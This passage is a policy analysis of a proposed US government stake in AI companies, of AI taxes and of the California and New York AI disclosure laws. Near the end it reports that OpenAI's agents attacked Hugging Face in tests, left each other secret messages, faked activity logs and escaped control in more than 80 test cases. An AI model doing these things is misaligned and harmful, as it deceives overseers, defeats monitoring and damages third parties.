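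A gift of stock would cost the government nothing but is legally awkward. One existing statute lets the Treasury accept donated stock, but it must sell the stock and use the proceeds to reduce the national debt. Other statutes let departments accept gifts that help with their own work, but a yearly payment to every citizen would be hard to fit under that description. The Constitution also requires Congress to appropriate any money that leaves the Treasury. Axios concluded that a deal with the AI companies would probably need an act of Congress, and the Financial Times said that it might. Donors who give to children's accounts can avoid much of this difficulty because the 2025 law that created the accounts already allows outside contributions.

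The administration can also pressure a company to agree. In 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. Many lawyers doubted that this was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the company had to disable them worldwide for most of the month. Mueller suggested that such controls could lead to public equity. A company that gave up shares to get its products back on the market would hardly be doing so voluntarily, and its shareholders might challenge the deal in court.

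### What 5 percent would be worth

Five percent of OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round. The same stake would be worth $62.5 billion at the November valuation of $1.25 trillion, or about $184 for each of 340 million Americans. If the shares went only to the roughly 73 million children under 18, each would get about $860 worth.

The $184 is the value of each American's share of the holding. A fund that paid out 5 percent of its value each year, the rate in the Sanders bill, would give each American about $9. If Anthropic and Alphabet also gave 5 percent, at November values of $1.6 trillion and $3.3 trillion, the three stakes together would be worth about $900 a person and pay about $45 a year. OpenAI would have to be worth $136 trillion, far more than the entire US stock market, for a 5 percent stake in it alone to pay each American $1,000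 a year at that rate.

At present prices, the stake would not make anyone rich, although Trump had promised it would. It makes more sense as insurance, because the public would hold something that gained value if AI took over a lot of paid work. Even then the sums would be modest. If OpenAI's value rose tenfold, each person's portion would be worth $1,840 and pay $92 a year.

Later fundraising would also shrink the government's percentage. If OpenAI increased its share count by a quarter, a 5 percent stake would fall to 4 percent. The public would not be poorer if the new investors paid a fair price, because the company would have their cash, but the public would get a smaller share of any later growth. The investor Mark Cuban raised dilution as an objection to the plan for the government to own close to half of each company, asking how much a stake would help taxpayers when AI companies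 still need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars. A negotiated deal would need its own rule on dilution.

### Intel, General Motors and AIG

By Dlouhy and Hordern's count in June, the government had invested in nearly a dozen companies since Trump returned to office, several of them in critical minerals. Trump cites the Intel stake most often. The largest earlier stakes were in the carmaker General Motors and the insurer AIG, which the government rescued during the 2008–2009 financial crisis.

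| Company | What the government put in | Stake | Voting terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | $8.9 billion in grants, at $20.47 a share | 9.9 percent | Votes with Intel's board on most matters; no board seat | Roughly $50 billion in value by July 2026 |
| General Motors, 2009 | About $50 billion in rescue money | 61 percent | By Treasury policy, votes only on directors and major transactions | Last shares sold in December 2013; loss of more than $10 billion |
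| AIG, 2008 | Up to $182 billion in loans and other support | About 80 percent, later 92 percent | Three independent trustees cast the votes until 2011 | Last shares sold in December 2012; overall gain of about $23 billion |

Intel's share price had risen nearly 400 percent by early July 2026, Axios reported, during a broad rally in chip stocks. The price was just under $25 when the government made its deal, so the government's stake had gained a little over $40 billion. Trump told TIME that the government had made about $60 billion, which would have required a share price of about $159 by late September. Either amount is an excellent return, but one lucky purchase in a rising market is poor evidence that another would do as well.

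The 2025 deal also removed conditions attached to Intel's original grants, including the government's right to share in unexpectedly high profits and to take money back if Intel missed its targets. The government therefore gave up some power over Intel's conduct in exchange for a financial interest in the company's share price.

The government had real power over General Motors and AIG, mostly because the companies needed money. The Obama administration forced out General Motors' chief executive, Rick Wagoner, in March 2009, months before the government owned stock in the company. AIG's chief executive lost his job as part of the first rescue loan. The government couldn't threaten to withhold a rescue from OpenAI, because private investors are eager to buy the company's shares and the government's stake would be a gift.

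The AIG case also shows what can happen when the government takes a stake on weak legal authority. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued over the stake. In 2015 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand equity in return for its loan, but awarded no damages because AIG would otherwise have gone bankrupt. Two years later, an appeals court threw out the case because Starr was not entitled to bring it. That left the question of legal authority unresolved nearly nine years after the deal.

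### Five percent of the shares and little control

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public shows how weak a minority shareholder's position can be. According to a Fortune article that month on the company's dual-class shares, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, a single special share, which the seven co-founders hold through a holding company, carries 50.1 percent of the vote. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote. Their control ends only after the number of co-founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be changed by amendment.

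Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote. If the other shares divided the remaining 49.9 percent equally, a government that owned 5 percent of them would cast about 2.5 percent of the vote. Even if it bought all of them, the founders could still outvote it.

OpenAI has a different structure with a similar effect. Under its October 2025 reorganization, its nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the business. Microsoft then owned about 27 percent, more than five times the stake OpenAI later discussed with the government, but could not choose the board.

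A government can get control by contract, with hardly any equity. In June 2025 the Trump administration obtained a "golden share" in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share pays no dividend, but it gives the president a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants. A similar share in OpenAI could carry a veto over the release of a model. The offer OpenAI reportedly discussed included no such right, so it would mostly share OpenAI's gains and add little to the government's power over safety.

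### Regulating a company the government partly owns

The stake could still affect safety by changing what officials want. Axios pointed out that the government would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the free-market Abundance Institute, told The Financial Express that an Intel-style stake shifts the government's attention from protecting the public interest to "ensuring that its investment pays off".

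The sums are small for a government. If officials delayed a model and OpenAI lost a tenth of its value, a 5 percent stake would fall by $6.25 billion. That is about $18 per American and less than a thousandth of a year's federal spending. The political interest is probably stronger than the financial one. A president who boasts about the profit on Intel would not want to explain a loss on OpenAI, and parents who saw AI shares fall in their children's accounts might blame the regulator.

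General Motors is a partial test of whether a government stake in a company compromises its regulation. In 2010, while the Treasury was a major shareholder, federal safety officials reviewed complaints about some of the company's cars and decided against a formal investigation. The cars had a faulty ignition switch, but General Motors did not recall them until 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. Ownership probably did not cause the 2010 decision, since the same officials had also decided against an investigation in 2007, before the rescue, and the Transportation Department's inspector general later blamed poor data analysis and training. But some critics in 2010 also suspected the government of treating Toyota harshly because it owned a competitor, a charge it would not have faced without its shares.

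With AI, the government could favor one company over another. If only OpenAI gave up stock, the government would gain when OpenAI took customers from Anthropic. David Sherman, a strategist at the computing network io.net, told Axios that a stake would give one company a government stamp of approval. Equal stakes in every developer would remove the reason to favor one, but the government would still have an interest in the growth of them all. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), that interest would fit well with Trump's hands-off policy on AI. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, feared that direct ownership would fuse companies with the state and lead to Chinese-style social control. A 5 percent stake without special rights would give the government far less power over a company than Sacks feared.

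Many observers suspect that OpenAI offered the shares to protect itself. The timing fits this suspicion, since the report appeared six days after OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to win favor. The Decoder added that a government with a stake would be more likely to bail the company out. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, one speaker suggested that Altman might also want government contracts.

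Altman was promoting public equity well before the government began holding up OpenAI's models, which counts against the simplest version of this suspicion. He could still both believe in the idea and find it useful. There is little sign so far that the offer has won OpenAI easier treatment. In the TIME interview, Trump threatened AI companies with penalties over reports that OpenAI's agents had breached federal websites, though he also repeated that he opposed AI regulation.

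Supporters of a stake can answer the conflict of interest by proposing nonvoting shares or an independent fund. Nonvoting shares would keep officials from voting on company decisions, but a 5 percent stake would give them almost no power anyway, and the shares would lose just as much value if a regulator blocked a model. An independent fund would help more. It could vote its AI shares without taking instructions from the Treasury, as the AIG trustees did with the government's shares. It could also gradually sell its OpenAI stock and buy shares in a broad mix of companies, which is close to what OpenAI's April paper described. The public would then depend less on the fortunes of one regulated company, but it would gain less if AI companies outgrew the rest of the market.

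Another answer is to move the rule-making elsewhere. The day before the stake became news, Altman proposed a US-led international forum to set AI standards, which Axios noted might let the government invest while being less involved in regulation. But the Commerce Department would presumably still decide on export controls. In June 2026 Lutnick was the cabinet member arguing for a wealth fund to hold AI shares, and he was also in charge of the export controls on Anthropic's models. He reportedly warned Altman that month against releasing GPT-5.6 without approval. An independent fund would keep him from controlling the shares, but he would still answer to a president who wanted their price to rise.

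## Taxes on AI firms paid in cash

Congress could also tax AI companies in cash instead of taking shares in them. Some of those who would have to pay support the idea. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested taxing AI companies to pay for a basic income, though only if AI permanently reduces the demand for human work.

### Amodei's conditional plan

Governments usually hesitate to raise taxes because growth is fragile and hard to achieve. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suspects that powerful AI would change this. It could make the economy grow extremely fast while replacing human thinking more broadly than earlier technologies did. Sharing the gains would then be the hard part.

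Amodei would begin with better government data on job losses and with incentives to keep people in work. These include tax breaks for employers that avoid layoffs, training grants, and wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. Long-term income support would follow only if job losses turned out to be large and lasting. This could be a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, funded by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which Anthropic backed in its June policy paper.

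He does not specify tax rates, the relevant companies, or the level of job loss that would trigger the payments. In 2025, he suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use, according to Allwork.Space. A tax at that rate could not pay for much of a basic income. Giving $1,000 a month to each of about 265 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year. For a 3 percent tax to cover that, AI firms would need annual revenue of $106 trillion, more than three times the output of the US economy.

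Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic committed $200 million to addressing job displacement but gave few details at first. A 3 percent tax on the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have cost it $486 million.

In January, Amodei made a moral case for higher taxes, arguing that AI could produce "extreme levels of inequality". He also wrote, as a practical warning to billionaires, that if they don't support a good version of such a tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob" (quoted in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026).

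### Proposals from OpenAI and in Congress

OpenAI's April policy paper, which also proposed the public wealth fund, suggested raising more money from capital through options such as higher taxes on corporate income, on capital gains "at the top" and on "sustained AI-driven returns", according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the paper also suggested taxing automated labor to make up for the payroll taxes that the government would lose.

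The most detailed bill is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), H.R. 10044, which Representative Greg Casar introduced on 6 August 2026 with two other Democrats. Large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of the tokens their models process or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. Companies bill for AI use by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of one. Both rates would rise if unemployment, including people who have given up looking for work, went above 5 percent. According to PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, all the money would go to a new jobs agency in the Labor Department. The agency would give grants to states, schools, nonprofits and others to hire people for work such as child care and building houses.

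Other proposals would tax the data centers where models run. On the day Casar introduced his bill, Senator Ron Wyden proposed a low single-digit percentage tax on data centers' receipts. Representative Andrea Salinas followed with H.R. 10102, a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that larger data centers use. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

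Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* would stop AI data centers from using bonus depreciation, a tax break that lets a business deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year. The extra revenue would pay for worker training and related help for five years, and workers would not have to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI.

### Profit and revenue

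The federal corporate income tax applies to what remains after a company deducts its costs, including wages, interest and equipment. Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment upfront, so a firm that earned $20 billion before equipment costs and spent $20 billion on chips would owe nothing that year. Its later deductions would be smaller, so the tax is mostly delayed. But a firm that keeps increasing its spending can delay it for a long time. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the AI developer inside SpaceX, are unprofitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. Larger technology companies are very profitable but also pay well below the official 21 percent rate. He cites effective rates of 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon.

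A tax on revenue allows no deductions. The table compares the two taxes for a firm with $100 billion in revenue.

| Firm's result for the year | 3 percent tax on revenue | 21 percent tax on profit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of $5 billion | $3 billion | Nothing |
| Profit of $5 billion | $3 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Profit of $14.3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Profit of $40 billion | $3 billion | $8.4 billion |

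If the firm's profit is $5 billion, the revenue tax takes 60 percent of it, and the firm would normally owe the profit tax as well. If it could deduct the revenue tax first, it would have $2 billion of taxable profit and pay $3.42 billion in total. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz's office has described a planned tax on AI revenue as "non-deductible". With such a tax at 3 percent, the same firm would pay $4.05 billion and keep less than a fifth of its profit. A firm making a loss would have to borrow or sell shares to pay. Once profits pass 14.3 percent of revenue, however, the revenue tax is smaller than the profit tax, so it would be harder on a struggling newcomer than on a very profitable leader.

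The two taxes also fall on different people. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that owners of capital bear about three-quarters of the corporate profit tax and workers bear the rest. A revenue tax works more like a sales tax. If every AI firm paid it, they could all raise prices by about 3.1 percent and pass the whole cost on to customers. A firm with cheaper, untaxed rivals would have to bear more of the tax itself.

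A multinational can avoid the profit tax by placing its patents and software in a subsidiary in a low-tax country and paying that subsidiary to use them. This does not reduce a tax on US sales. The main weakness of a revenue tax is that firms could label AI revenue as something else. Google, for example, could include its models in an office software subscription and attribute most of the price to email and storage. A company that uses its own data centers can also avoid a tax on data center sales, because it doesn't sell the computing power.

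*Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), by Wyden's Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee, addresses the ownership problem by setting minimum receipts for the largest companies. The government would calculate these from the cost of running the data center plus a profit margin. If a center cost $8 billion a year and the margin were 25 percent, the company would pay tax on at least $10 billion, even if it had sold nothing.

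### Tokens and computing power

Casar argued in The American Prospect that tokens make a workable tax base because AI companies already count them to bill their largest customers. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, is skeptical, asking in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), "How do you actually identify one token in a digital" economy. Companies divide text into tokens of different lengths, so a fixed charge per token would reward a firm for using longer ones. Casar's bill partly avoids this problem by taxing the tokens' market value. He told DealBook, in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, that taxing revenue instead whenever that would raise more money would stop companies from gaming the definition of a token.

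The token tax would matter most for companies that let many people use their models for free. Suppose a firm processes tokens worth $10 billion at market prices but collects only $5 billion because many users pay nothing. Its tax would be $200 million based on tokens or $150 million based on revenue, and it would pay the larger amount.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no seller to tax. Under Casar's bill, the company that deploys such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Tax officials would then have to work out whether a company employs fewer people because of AI, weak sales or a reorganization it had planned anyway.

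Computing power is easier to measure, since chips and electricity meters are physical. But a tax on it would fall on firms long before they made a profit, and on medical research as much as on chatbots. It would also give firms a reason to build abroad. The Tax Foundation, a center-right research group, makes the same objection even to removing bonus depreciation. Wyden's staff reply that the biggest companies will spend roughly $700 billion on data centers this year and don't need an incentive. Their proposal would cover data centers in space that serve American customers, but it doesn't settle how to treat those in other countries.

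Supporters of a token tax also want to discourage companies from replacing workers. Employers pay payroll tax on wages but can deduct the full cost of a machine immediately. Bill Gates argued that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). But a token tax would raise the cost of AI that helps a nurse or an engineer do more. Choi and Connell (2026) extend an economic model of automation in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* and find that any fixed policy is too fragile, because nobody knows whether AI will mainly replace workers or make them more productive.

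Casar's rates would at least adjust to unemployment, though unemployment is a crude measure of job losses from AI. It stayed above 5 percent from 2008 to 2015 because of a financial crisis. In a similar slump, the tax on AI would rise even if AI had eliminated no jobs.

### Capital gains

Investors pay capital gains tax when they sell an asset for more than they paid for it. The top federal rate is 23.8 percent, compared with 37 percent on wages before payroll tax. A founder who sold shares for a gain of $10 billion would owe about $2.4 billion, even if the company had never made a profit, because the share price reflects the profits buyers expect later. Of the tax bases considered here, only capital gains can raise revenue from the value of a fast-growing, loss-making firm without taking cash from the firm itself.

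The founder can avoid the tax by not selling. Wealthy shareholders often borrow against their shares to cover their spending, and if they hold the shares until they die, their heirs owe no tax on the gain up to that point. Giving shares to charity also avoids the tax, so Anthropic's founders, who have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, could owe nothing on that part. Pension funds, university endowments and most foreign investors don't pay the tax either. A higher rate alone would therefore raise less than the share prices suggest, and it would encourage people to hold their shares longer. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a progressive research group, wants Congress to tax at least some gains as they accrue or when heirs inherit them, Leddy reports.

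### Labor's share and the economists' advice

About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to Ramzanali. A single worker earning $100,000 generates about $28,000 in federal income and payroll taxes. If the employer paid the same $100,000 to an unprofitable AI firm, the employer would deduct the cost and the AI firm would owe no profit tax.

It is harder to establish whether this is already happening on a large scale. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put workers' share of output in the nonfarm business sector at 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025, then the lowest since records began in 1947. Supporters of AI taxes can cite that record, but the share had been above 60 percent until the early 2000s and most of the fall came before ChatGPT existed, so today's AI can't be the main cause. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation told Roll Call that the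 worst predictions about jobs "haven't really materialized". Altman said in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider what governments should do if machines eventually perform virtually all valuable work. As labor's share of income shrinks toward zero, so does the maximum revenue from a wage tax. They would then have governments rely mainly on consumption taxes, which people who live off AI shares would pay when they spend their money. In their model, a constant 25 percent consumption tax has the same effect as a 20 percent wage tax plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth. The poor would also pay the consumption tax, but in the model the government returns the revenue in equal payments to everyone, which makes the system progressive overall.

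Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only in final, nonbusiness use. A tax on a bank's AI use raises the bank's costs and can discourage useful investment, whereas a tax on a person's chatbot subscription is a tax on consumption. Casar's bill, by contrast, would also tax sales to businesses. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge an argument for taxing business use from other work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who find that taxing technology that displaces workers can steer inventors toward tools that assist workers. That effect fades once human labor has lost most of its value.

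A company's profits can include both a normal return, which is the minimum investors needed to go ahead, and a rent, which is anything above that. If investors would build a data center for an 8 percent return and it earns 30 percent, a tax on the other 22 points would not have stopped them from building it. OpenAI's idea of taxing "sustained AI-driven returns" seems aimed at rents. In practice, a high return may partly reward investors for the risk that the project would fail, so taxing successful projects without compensating investors in failed ones will deter some investment.

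In theory, a tax can fall only on rents if firms deduct investment immediately, get refunds for losses and cannot deduct interest. Bonus depreciation allows the immediate deduction, so ending it for data centers, as Warner and Wyden propose, would move the tax away from that design. But the current system also lets firms deduct much of their interest, and the two deductions together can subsidize data centers built with borrowed money.

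Much later, AI systems might own and reinvest most of the economy's wealth without any human consuming it. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the systems' capital directly, at about 4 percent a year in their simplest model. Their advice for the present economy is more conventional. The Tax Foundation also favors a shift toward consumption taxes, whatever happens with AI. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon doubt that a tax on AI would do nearly as much as its supporters hope. Leddy reports that they would rather change how the government taxes capital in general.

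### The windfall clause

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a voluntary alternative in 2020. Under their windfall clause, an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous, for instance more than 1 percent of the world's economic output. That threshold is now over $1 trillion a year, so the promise costs a company almost nothing when it signs.

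OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and assigned anything beyond that to its nonprofit. It dropped the caps in its 2025 reorganization, before any investor had reached them. A windfall clause in a binding contract would be harder to drop, but the company would still choose the threshold and the beneficiaries.

### A cash tax compared with a stake

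The profit tax already gives the government something like a nonvoting stake in any firm that has profits to tax. If a firm makes $5 billion in profit, the government collects $1.05 billion. A 5 percent shareholder has a claim on only $198 million of what remains, and receives it in cash only if the firm pays it out.

Until then, a stake has the advantage of immediate value. Five percent of OpenAI was worth $62.5 billion in November even though the company made no profit, and a government holding that stake could have sold some of it for cash. A revenue tax also raises money early. If the AI boom ended in a crash, the Treasury would keep the revenue tax it had already collected, while a fund that had kept its shares could lose most of their value. If AI firms came to dominate the economy, the shares would gain far more than a 3 percent revenue tax would raise. Korinek and Lockwood add that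 these gains would come just as wage taxes were raising less.

Neither tax requires anyone to value a private company. Officials would have to decide each year how much of Alphabet's revenue comes from AI, whereas a one-time transfer of shares raises such questions mainly at the start. A tax gives the government no vote or board seat, and tax inspectors examine a company's accounts but not its safety tests. A tax is also easier to undo, because a later Congress could cut the rate to zero through reconciliation, while shares would stay in public hands until the government sold them.

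## State disclosure laws in California and New York

Congress has not required AI firms to reveal how they test their models, but three states have. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California and New York laws are the usual baseline for judging federal disclosure bills, though Congress could override both.

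### Which firms have to disclose, and what

Both states started with tougher bills. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, Mission Local reports. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, returned with a narrower bill, and Newsom signed it a year later. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 closely follows California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

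California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the threshold in the Sanders bill. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, but the law sets no penalty if they don't. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definitions.

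A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how the developer manages catastrophic risk. Both laws define catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

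The framework must cover ten topics, including how the firm decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, and manages risks from models it uses only internally. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. So a firm could presumably satisfy the item on outside evaluators by writing that it rarely uses any.

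With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It must send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from its published documents if it explains why.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
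|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Revenue threshold for most duties | More than $500 million a year | Same |
| Published documents | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
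| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle the risk of critical incidents | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue | Attorney general; employees over retaliation | Attorney general |
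| First official summary of incidents | Due from 1 January 2027 | Due from 1 January 2028 |

New York adds a registration system. A large developer must file a statement with the new office every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. If the company is private, it must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it.

California's whistleblower rules protect employees who report a serious danger or a breach of SB 53 to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the rules cover only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices a danger while building a model may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments for narrowing eligibility.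 The engineer could still rely on California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but not necessarily to report a danger that breaks no law.

### The watchdog's allegations against OpenAI

The first public dispute over SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its safety plan, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that the plan required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

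*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident in its compliance. The company called the plan's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that this model could not, though it admitted it had no definitive test for that ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not comment on whether it was investigating.

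In May OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a new document for regulators. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each kind. In September the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had published no tiers for its next three major releases, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document showed how its practices fit specific regulations.

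The September allegation is harder to answer than the February one, which depends on how an unclear sentence is interpreted. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it assigned them privately, it still had to publish a summary of the assessments and their results. OpenAI did publish cybersecurity results under the older plan and gave Astra its highest rating, "critical", so it can argue that it met the duty for cybersecurity. That defense doesn't work for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older plan does not assess.

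The Midas Project cannot take either allegation to court, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. But it could make its case using only OpenAI's own publications. Without the legal duty to publish a framework and follow it, a missing risk tier would at most have broken a voluntary commitment.

### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, half a year after SB 53 took effect. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. According to Mission Local, the law did not cover cases disclosed later either, including unauthorized access by Anthropic and Meta systems and the hijacking of the German wiki.

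Most categories of critical safety incident require serious harm. A developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk. It must also report a loss of control, or tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), if this causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far less than $1 billion.

A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed. This duty applies only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's models arguably met this description. Investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether models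 would falsify records. Snow spoke before the investigators published these findings in late August. The state could still reply that the deception didn't show a large enough increase in catastrophic risk, since the law doesn't specify how large the increase must be.

New York's 72-hour deadline would not have changed the result, because its law defines incidents the same way. However, the New York office can add reporting requirements by rule, so it may be able to cover near misses without a new statute.

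Any deadline also depends on the firm noticing what its models have done. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident. New York's 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe one occurred. New York's standard prevents the developer from waiting for a full investigation, but it does not help if nobody is monitoring the models.

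The public does not know how many incidents firms have reported to California. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first official summary, due from January, will contain only anonymous totals. At the August hearing Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Enforcement and the size of the penalties

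By early December, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had not announced any penalty under SB 53. He sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, but the title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can, however, rest on a breach of another statute.

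Those older laws give Bonta stronger remedies. SB 53 provides for a fine, while the suit also asks the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The fine for unfair competition is only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misled customer as a separate violation.

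SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of a firm's annual revenue, because the fine applies only to firms with revenue of at least $500 million. The share is far smaller for the leading developers. Anthropic, for example, took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. If each of the Midas Project's three September allegations counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

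A firm that compared only the direct costs might prefer to pay the fine. If postponing a launch by one day to finish a risk assessment cost Anthropic 2 percent of that day's revenue, it would lose $1.8 million, more than the maximum fine for skipping the assessment. Fines could add up if a court treated each day without a required document as a new violation, but SB 53 does not specify whether it should. For now, a firm probably has more to fear from bad publicity, or from an investigation that exposes other problems, than from the fine.

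### What a published plan can show

The argument for laws like SB 53 is that officials know too little about AI to write detailed rules yet. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that regulating too early could lock in bad policies, while waiting too long could leave people exposed to serious risks. They propose letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and having the government check it. They also write that California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents.

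So far, California has been better at getting firms to publish plans than at checking them. A court can compare a firm's conduct with its plan, but it has no standard for judging the plan itself. Suppose one developer promises to run twenty tests before every release and skips one, while another promises only to "consider" the risks and does so briefly. Only the first has broken the law, even though it was far more careful. This gives firms a reason to promise little and write vaguely.

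Many of the plans were vague before they became binding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), published the month before SB 53 took effect, scored every company below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because the company relied on words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had identified yet. A firm can also weaken its plan later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

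The public record can also be incomplete. Xinhua reports that, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests but had made only 27 of them public. SB 53 probably did not require it to publish the others.

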